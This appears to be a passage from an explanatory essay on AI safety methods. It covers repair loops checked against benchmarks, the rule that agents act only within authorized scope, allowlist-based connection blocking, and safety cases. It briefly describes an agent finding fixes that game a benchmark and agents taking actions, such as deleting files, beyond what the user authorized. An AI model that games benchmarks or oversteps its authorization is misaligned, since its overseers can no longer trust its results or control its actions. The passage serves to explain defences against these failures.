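This process resembles the repair loop for small networks, but it uses a benchmark instead of a verifier. An agent that keeps the best of many attempts may find a fix that works better on the benchmark than on the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents hadn't used and in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. The methods still worked in these tests, and on models more than four times as large.

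### Staying within an authorized scope

Language models increasingly work as agents that run programs and use websites, so developers also need rules about actions. One such rule is that an agent may do only what its user or developer has authorized.

Part of this rule can be written as a formula, like the one-line cap on the vehicle's speed. A developer can list the computers an agent may contact and have an ordinary program block all other connections, though the program has to cover every route the agent could use. But whether deleting a certain file is part of what the user asked for can't be decided from a list. It depends on the conversation and the purpose of the task, so it again needs a grader.

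Since nobody can prove that a model obeys such a rule, developers have turned to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The carmaker's assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 is an argument of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training the company's most capable models.

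In a safety case, a developer can use test results after safety training as evidence of how often the model breaks a rule. This evidence relies on the grader's judgments and applies only to prompts like those in the tests and to the exact model tested. A safety case for Llama-2-7B-Chat would no longer hold after a customer fine-tuned the model to summarize conversations.
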